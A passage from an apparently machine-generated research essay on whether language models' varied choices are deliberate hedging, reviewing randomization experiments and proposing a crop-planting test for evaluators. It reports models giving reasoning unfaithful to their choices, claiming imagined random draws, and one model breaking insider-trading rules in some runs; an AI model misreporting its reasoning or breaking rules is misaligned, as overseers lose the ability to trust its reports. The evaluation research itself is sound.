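| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 points | 1.4 points | 62% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 points | 3.0 points | 38%, largest prize | Yes |
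| Gemma 4 | 17.6 points | 0.9 points | 7% | Yes |

The remaining errors are about as small as sampling allows. A perfect randomizer would still show an average error of about 2.5 points if it gave as many answers as Haiku, Luna and Gemini did, and about 1.3 points if it gave as many as the other three, which answered more often.

All six models could therefore choose randomly when the prompt specified the odds and supplied a tool. In the game, Gemma usually didn't try to randomize. Nemotron did draw random numbers, but as the player trying to mismatch, its choices stayed far from the equilibrium frequencies, apparently because it used the wrong odds. For the four models with a "Yes" in the last column, Foster estimated that an informed opponent could earn about 4 to 14 percent more than at equilibrium.

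People also struggle with this game. In Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's original experiment, 96 percent of the human players in the matching role chose the action with the largest prize, although in equilibrium they would choose it 50 percent of the time. Favouring the larger prize is therefore not a defect unique to language models.

### Why the frequencies can mislead

Foster's results for a stated probability of one half show how little an evaluator can infer from frequencies alone. Without the tool, Luna chose the letter named in the prompt 84 percent of the time, while Gemini chose it 51 percent of the time. Gemini's nearly even total doesn't show that it randomized successfully, because it averages 35 percent when the prompt listed the named letter first and 67 percent when it listed that letter second. With the tool available, both models drew random numbers in every decision and came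 close to the stated probabilities, so Luna's skewed choices without it don't show that Luna was unwilling to randomize.

A fixed rule can also produce balanced totals. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.5 tended to choose the action that beats the first one listed. It usually chose paper when the list began with rock, and rock when the list began with scissors. Its choices would be much more even when averaged over all possible orders, but an opponent who knew the order could often predict them.

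Models that can see their earlier answers sometimes match the requested proportions too exactly. Foster had them make ten choices in a row between two letters, each with a probability of one half. Gemma chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, whereas independent coin flips would do so in about 12. When told to choose one letter with a probability of one third, it chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Gemma was clearly responding to the requested proportions, but it was filling a quota instead of making each choice independently.

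Recording when a model calls a random-number tool, and whether its answer follows from the number, is more informative than tallying its answers. But using the tool doesn't by itself show that the model has a purpose of its own. All six models used it in nearly every decision when the prompt specified which probabilities to produce, but several used it much less in the game, where they had to work out for themselves that randomizing would help.

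## How to test whether a model's varying choices are hedging

To find out whether a model's varied answers are hedging, an evaluator has to change how much the model gains by varying them and see whether the amount of variation changes. Most current scores only measure how much the answers vary. Wasson and colleagues point out that variability does not by itself show that a model's choices are irrational, but several scores count it as a fault.

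### Variance as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

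Suppose A is the correct treatment and a model picks it 60 percent of the time. If we score A as 1 and B as 0, the model's average is 0.6, so its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its error-incoherence is 0.24 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.6. If B were correct, the same answers would have a squared bias of 0.36 and an error-incoherence of 0.4. The paper mainly uses a version based on logarithms of probabilities instead of squares, but reports similar results with both.

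Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When the researchers split a model's answers to each question into halves by reasoning length, the longer half was more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

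*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one can, so the pattern may come from the questions instead of the models. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the measure itself, because a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, while a rock counts as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the Hot Mess paper's authors, replied that having such a model would put us in a much better position. Error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors, not their size, so the two sides are partly talking about different things.

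When only one answer is right, it makes sense to count variance as error, because any variation includes some wrong answers. There is no single target from which to measure bias when several answers are acceptable. Hägele and colleagues accept this, and for open-ended safety questions they report only how widely the answers spread. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected. If several of those responses were acceptable, the spread does not show that any of them was a mistake.

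In their software tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each program by the tests it passed, so two different programs that passed every test both had zero error, and the difference between them did not count as variance. An evaluator could similarly score all 100 hospital recommendations by their combined result, instead of comparing each one with a fixed answer. They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number averaged. This helps on a science question, but a majority vote over many samples would give all 100 hospitals the same advice and so remove the hedge.

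Other methods use statistical models that treat variation in choices as error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats some game scenarios ten times and uses the variation to estimate how precisely an AI model decides and how often it lapses. An AI model that was hedging would probably get a low precision estimate.

### A score for decisiveness

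Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, penalize varied choices even when both options are acceptable. They put nine models into three simulated jobs, each with a choice between two defensible actions. In one, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policies, and the model can answer directly or follow an instruction to send a link. If p is the share of runs in which the model takes a given action, then

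decisiveness = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

The researchers average this decisiveness score over five levels of stakes. It is 1 for a model that always makes the same choice and 0 for one that splits evenly. A model that splits 90/10 gets 0.64, and one that splits 60/40 gets 1 − 4 × 0.24 = 0.04, whatever the reason for the split. The overall score is the geometric mean of four measures, so a model with a decisiveness of 0.04 can get at most 0.45 overall, even if its other three scores are perfect.

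They justify the penalty by arguing that a model near 50/50 treats identical cases in opposite ways, and that nobody can predict its choice or defend it on moral grounds. The score does not penalize caution, since a model that always waits for a human counts as fully decisive. The argument is strong when each decision affects a different customer and the decisions are not linked. It is weaker for the 100 hospitals, where treating every case alike creates the shared risk. People also sometimes accept chance as a fair way to treat similar cases differently, as they did when they chose a coin flip to allocate the kidney.

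Decisiveness can also be low when a model never varies its answer to a given prompt, because the researchers pool five wordings of each scenario before computing it. A model that always takes the action in three wordings and never in the other two has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04. Their separate stability score would be close to 0 for this model and close to 1 for a model that split 60/40 in every wording.

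Temperature, a sampling setting, also affects how much a model's choices vary. In an earlier scenario about insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 percent of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3 percent at 0.6. By the formula above, that change in temperature would lower its decisiveness from 0.80 to less than 0.01.

The test in this study most relevant to hedging uses a dominated option. The researchers added information that made one action better for everyone involved and gave the model explicit permission to take it. In the financial-service scenario, six of the nine models had a decisiveness below 0.20. GPT-5.4, Mistral Large, GLM 5.1 and Llama 3.3 were all indecisive at first. With the added information, GPT-5.4 chose the better action every time, but the other three often still failed to choose it.

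Hedging is a poor explanation for the variation in those three models' choices, since it continued when it could only do harm. GPT-5.4's choices fit hedging, but they also fit ordinary noise, because a model that makes mistakes only when the options are close would also stop varying once the choice became easy. A better test would remove the benefit of hedging while keeping the two options almost as close as before.

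Libert and colleagues warn that training models to score well on their measures could make the models rigid. They recommend using the scores to check models rather than to reward them during training.

### A combined test

Researchers have used most parts of the test below separately, on people or on models, but no published study appears to have run the whole test on a language model.

The test extends the earlier farmer example to ten fields, and the evaluator asks a model to choose a crop for one of them. A field still yields 50 sacks if its crop suits the year's weather. There is a 55 percent chance of a wet year, which suits crop A. The evaluator states in the prompt that the farmer's score is the square root of the total harvest, and so doesn't have to guess the model's attitude to risk.

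The best plan is to plant A in six fields and B in four, which has an expected score of 15.89. Planting A everywhere has an expected score of 12.30. If the model answers about each field in a separate conversation and picks A with probability 0.6, the expected score is 15.66, so randomizing this way achieves most of the possible gain over planting A everywhere.

First, the evaluator fixes the wording and the sampling settings, lists each crop first in half the prompts, and analyses the results for each order separately. If the model picks whichever crop comes first, the split is an order effect and the later steps will be hard to interpret.

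The prompt then includes an announcement that the same question will come up for all ten fields and that the model won't see its other answers. This is meant to inform the model that there is something to hedge. It isn't meant to rule out other causes of variation, which was a purpose of the announcement Agranov and Ortoleva made to people.

Next, the evaluator offers a tool that returns a random number, at first for free. The model should state its rule, such as "A if the number is below 0.6", before it draws. Otherwise the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the number decided the answer. At even odds, "A if below 0.5" and "A if 0.5 or above" are equally good rules, so every answer fits one of them. Foster found that Gemma 4's choices fitted only the second kind of rule in 201 of 480 such decisions.

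The evaluator then charges one sack per draw. The fee lowers the expected score by about 0.3, while randomizing raises it by more than 3 compared with always planting A. A model that is hedging should therefore pay if it has no other way to vary its answers. The evaluator should also offer the paid tool when a wet year is certain, to check that the model doesn't pay for a useless random number.

In another version, the model sees its earlier choices. It can now reach the six-to-four split by counting and no longer needs the tool.

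The most important step removes the value of hedging. The evaluator can do this in three ways, each of which changes a different part of the prompt:

- the score depends on the harvest of one field, picked at random
- each field has its own weather, unrelated to the others
- the score is the number of sacks instead of its square root

In all three versions the best plan is to plant A everywhere, although A is still only slightly more likely than B to succeed in any one field. A hedging model should go from 60 to 100 percent A, while a model making mistakes between two close options should stay near 60 percent. With 400 answers in each version, a change of 10 percentage points would be nearly three times its standard error. Each version also changes the score gap between the crops, which might slightly affect a model that is making mistakes, so the evaluator should look for the same change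 in all three.

If a cautious model doesn't know the chance of a wet year, it may still randomize when only one field counts, because Raiffa's coin flip works even for a single bet. The evaluator can test for this kind of hedging by withholding the 55 percent figure and then supplying it. Telling the model that the year will definitely be wet is a weaker test, because it makes the choice easy for every kind of model.

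Finally, the evaluator adds crop C, which yields 40 sacks in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Crop A yields at least as much in any weather, so there is no reason to include C in a hedge.

The table gives the predictions. "Cautious randomizing" means randomizing within a single choice because the odds are unknown.

| Change | Hedging over the total | Cautious randomizing | One noisy ranking | Mixture of rankings | No settled preference |
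|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the crops | Same split | Same split | Same split | Same split | May follow the order |
| Announce ten linked choices | Variation starts or grows | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Offer a free random number | Uses it | Uses it | Uses it only near a tie | Rarely uses it | May use it |
| Charge a small fee | Pays | Pays | Declines | Declines | Declines |
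| Show earlier choices | Six A and four B in every run | Fresh draw each time | Little change | May keep one ranking | May repeat or alternate |
| Remove the value of hedging | Always A | Continues if the odds are unknown | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Supply the missing odds, one field counted | Always A | Stops | Continues | Continues | May continue |
| Add the dominated crop | Never picks it | Never picks it | Sometimes picks it | Never picks it | Never picks it |

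These predictions are for pure cases. A model that hedges but also makes mistakes might raise its share of A from 60 to 90 percent when hedging loses its value. Incoherence is the better explanation when the choices fit no column or combination of columns, for example if a model pays for random numbers when they are useless but refuses free ones when they would help.

A model can calculate the answer to the crop question, so a model that understands the question is unlikely to have unsettled preferences about it. For a choice between values, such as survival and comfort, the evaluator would also need the sweetening test to tell indifference from a gap in the model's preferences.

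### Ten choices in a row

The share of A cannot distinguish a plan from a series of random draws, but the variation between runs can. Suppose a model makes ten choices in each run and picks A 60 percent of the time overall. If it draws independently each time, the number of A picks has a variance of

10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4

If a model picks A exactly six times in every run of ten choices, the number of A picks has zero variance across runs. If the model instead picks a ranking at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout, it picks A all ten times in 60 percent of runs and never in the rest.

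| How the model chooses | A picks in a run of ten | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a six-to-four split | Always 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Draws independently each time | Usually 4 to 8 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Draws one ranking for the run | 10 or 0 | 6 | 24 |

The evaluator doesn't need many runs to tell hedging from independent draws. Independent draws give exactly six A picks in about a quarter of runs, so five such runs in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. With 30 runs, the estimated variance for independent draws would typically be off by about 0.6.

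A low variance shows that something is controlling the total, but that something could be the prompts. A model that always picks the first-listed crop would also have zero variance if the evaluator listed A first in exactly six of every ten questions. Choosing the order at random for each question would raise that model's variance and expose the habit.

Comparing a model's choices with its history hidden and with it visible is more informative. When a hedging model can't see its earlier choices, it can do no more than draw independently, so its variance should be about 2.4. When it can see them, its variance should fall to around zero. A model with independent noise should stay near 2.4 in both cases. If a model copies its first answer when it can see it, its variance will rise towards 24. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) ran each prompt in a fresh session because models often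 try to stay consistent with what they said earlier in a conversation.

Foster's experiments show why even this comparison doesn't establish hedging. Gemma 4 filled its quotas in a task with no prizes and no total, so there was nothing to hedge. Qwen3.8 did the same in 41 of 48 runs when the odds were one third. When told to choose with equal probability, Nemotron 3.5 instead picked the letter named in the prompt eight or nine times out of ten in 26 of its 48 runs.

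The evaluator can keep the ten choices and the visible history but replace the shared harvest with an opponent who can see the earlier choices. This opponent would exploit an exact split of six A's and four B's, because once the model had picked A six times, every remaining choice would be B. A model that varies its choices for a purpose should stop filling the quota and draw each choice independently.

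### What existing studies have tested

Foster's study comes closest to this design, but it didn't charge for the random-number tool and had no version in which randomizing stopped being useful. Yang's horse-racing game came closer to removing the reason to randomize, because some opponents were predictable, but changing the opponent also changes which horses look attractive.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested whether two copies of the same model would give different answers when that was their goal. Their answers still matched 27 percent of the time on average. When the researchers asked models to pick at random from a list of valid answers, copies matched only 12 percent of the time. The models could therefore vary their answers more than they did when the task required it.

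So a model that plants A in every field even when the total counts may have no preference for hedging, or it may have overlooked the benefit. The evaluator could add a version that explains the benefit without recommending anything, as the videos in the urn experiment did for people. If the model then starts to vary its choices, the evaluator could keep the explanation in the prompt but make only one field count. A model that was hedging should stop varying, while one that was merely following a hint would continue.

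### Described stakes and familiar experiments

The farmer's harvest is only text, and it is unclear how much described stakes matter to a model. In Foster's matching game, multiplying all the prizes by ten changed no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points. Particular amounts sometimes affected choices, but not steadily in one direction as the prizes grew. In one version, Gemma 4, answering without reasoning, chose one action 21 percent of the time when the basic prize was $10, 40 percent at $100 and 25 percent at $1,000. Foster concludes that the amounts affected choices the way wording does. Raising the described stakes is therefore a poor way to make a model take the test seriously.

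However, changes in relative prizes had large effects, and the combined test depends on relative scores. The test measures whether a model's choices follow the stated scoring rule, which the model can do without receiving anything.

Evaluators can also make choices matter a little more. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), five models chose between two tasks and then carried out the one they chose. Even then, the models were much more likely to pick a task when the prompt promised $1,000 for completing it, although a model has no use for the money. An evaluator could adapt this method so that some choices give the model more work, but only after checking that it avoids extra work elsewhere.

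A model may also recognize the experiment. At the $100 prize level, Gemini 3.8 Flash named Goeree or Holt, the game's designers, in 13 percent of its replies overall and 42 percent in one version of the game. Recognition didn't lead it to the equilibrium strategy. As the matching player in the version with the largest prize, it named them in 27 percent of replies and chose the action with that prize 98 percent of the time. People in the original experiment chose that action about as often, so a model that had memorized the results could have reproduced them without reasoning about the game.

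The published lottery pairs from experiments on people carry the same risk. A model is less likely to recognize them if the stories and numbers are new. Testers can also include questions that resemble a famous experiment but have a different best answer, such as the farmer's fields with unrelated weather. A model that recalls the standard advice to diversify will get those questions wrong.

### Imitating people who diversify

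Even with a new story, a model may spread its choices because people in its training text spread theirs. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) show that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 readily copy human choices. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people prefer one of them, for example that they take 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery with an equal chance of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and strongly favoured fixed sums in the currency people were said to prefer.

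In a second experiment, the reported choices were no evidence of a preference, because people took 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would who valued the currencies equally. The models still copied the apparent preference. The models also copied loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, after reading scientific papers that described it as a bias. The larger the bias a paper reported, the larger the models' bias became.

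The copied currency preference weakened as it became more expensive to follow, and was weakest when the fixed sum was 5, half the lottery's average value. A model that imitates people can therefore respond to costs, just as one that hedges would. So if a model stops using a random-number tool when the fee rises, that alone doesn't show why it was using the tool.

Removing the value of hedging should separate the two explanations better, because people often keep mixing their choices when mixing can only hurt them. A model that had copied this habit would keep planting some of crop B when only one field counted. The evaluator could also tell the model in one version that most farmers plant a single crop, and in another that most plant both. This wouldn't change the farmer's scores, so a hedging model should ignore the added information, while an imitating model would probably follow it.

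Similar results in people and models would not show whether the models are hedging. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that similar choices alone do not show that the same mechanism produces them. A model could match the share of students who varied their answers in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment without having any of the students' reasons.

Hedging can be both imitated and deliberate, though. A model might have learned from textbooks to diversify only when the total across its choices matters. If its choices follow that rule in new situations, its variation is deliberate in the behavioural sense.

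### Reasons that models give

Experimenters often ask people why they varied their answers. A language model will usually answer this question too, but its answer may have little to do with what produced its choices.

A model's claim to be choosing at random can be tested against its choices. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* examined forced choices between people or groups in which models said they were choosing at random. It checked whether a model favoured the same target in two versions of a prompt. Random choices would match about half the time, but most models' choices matched more often. One model's choices matched in 65 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the test. When told to answer at random, most models still showed strong preferences.

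Foster found replies describing random draws that apparently had no effect on the model's choice. In the task with stated probabilities, a keyword search found an imagined result, such as a coin landing or a number coming up, in 82 percent of Nemotron's replies, 65 percent of Gemma 4's and 36 percent of Gemini's. When the two letters had unequal odds, real draws would have selected the less likely one about 17 percent of the time. Gemma and Gemini never chose it, and Nemotron chose it in about 1 percent of replies, so the imagined draws almost always favored the more likely letter. The keyword search is a crude measure, and for Gemini it covered only a summary of the reasoning, but the gap between the expected and actual choices is too large for this to matter much.

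A model can give sensible-sounding reasons for opposite choices. Foster read 20 replies that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave as the mismatching player, ten choosing each action. Haiku worked out the equilibrium mixture in all 20. When it chose one action, it cited that action's larger weight in the mixture. When it chose the other, it argued that the two players would get more money in total. Haiku may have switched between two real ways of breaking a tie, which would be a mixture of rankings. Or it may have chosen an action first and then found an argument for it. An evaluator could test this by changing the prizes so that both arguments favoured the same action. If the arguments were guiding the choices, the variation should mostly disappear.

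Models' reports have some value. Nahum and colleagues asked models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100, and in separate sessions had them choose between pairs of tasks. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the alternative. When it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly. Such ratings could help an evaluator find nearly tied pairs, where noise is most likely, but they don't show that a model knows why it chose a task.

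General principles seem to be a weaker guide. Gu and colleagues asked models to endorse or reject a principle and then gave them concrete cases. The share of answers that followed the principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of that change may be reasonable. For example, one case raised the number of people sacrificed to save five from one to two, and a model that accepts the first trade need not accept the second. Another question asked whether people value looks over money in a partner, which is about people rather than the model's own principles.

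An evaluator can test a model's stated reasons by introducing a known influence on its choice and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how faithfully models report their reasoning, searches the written reasoning for phrases that acknowledge influences such as a hidden answer key or a supposed earlier answer. In the crop test, the evaluator could change the order of the options. If swapping the crops reverses a model's choice but its reasoning mentions only the weather, the evaluator should also distrust any claim by that model that it is spreading the farmer's risk.
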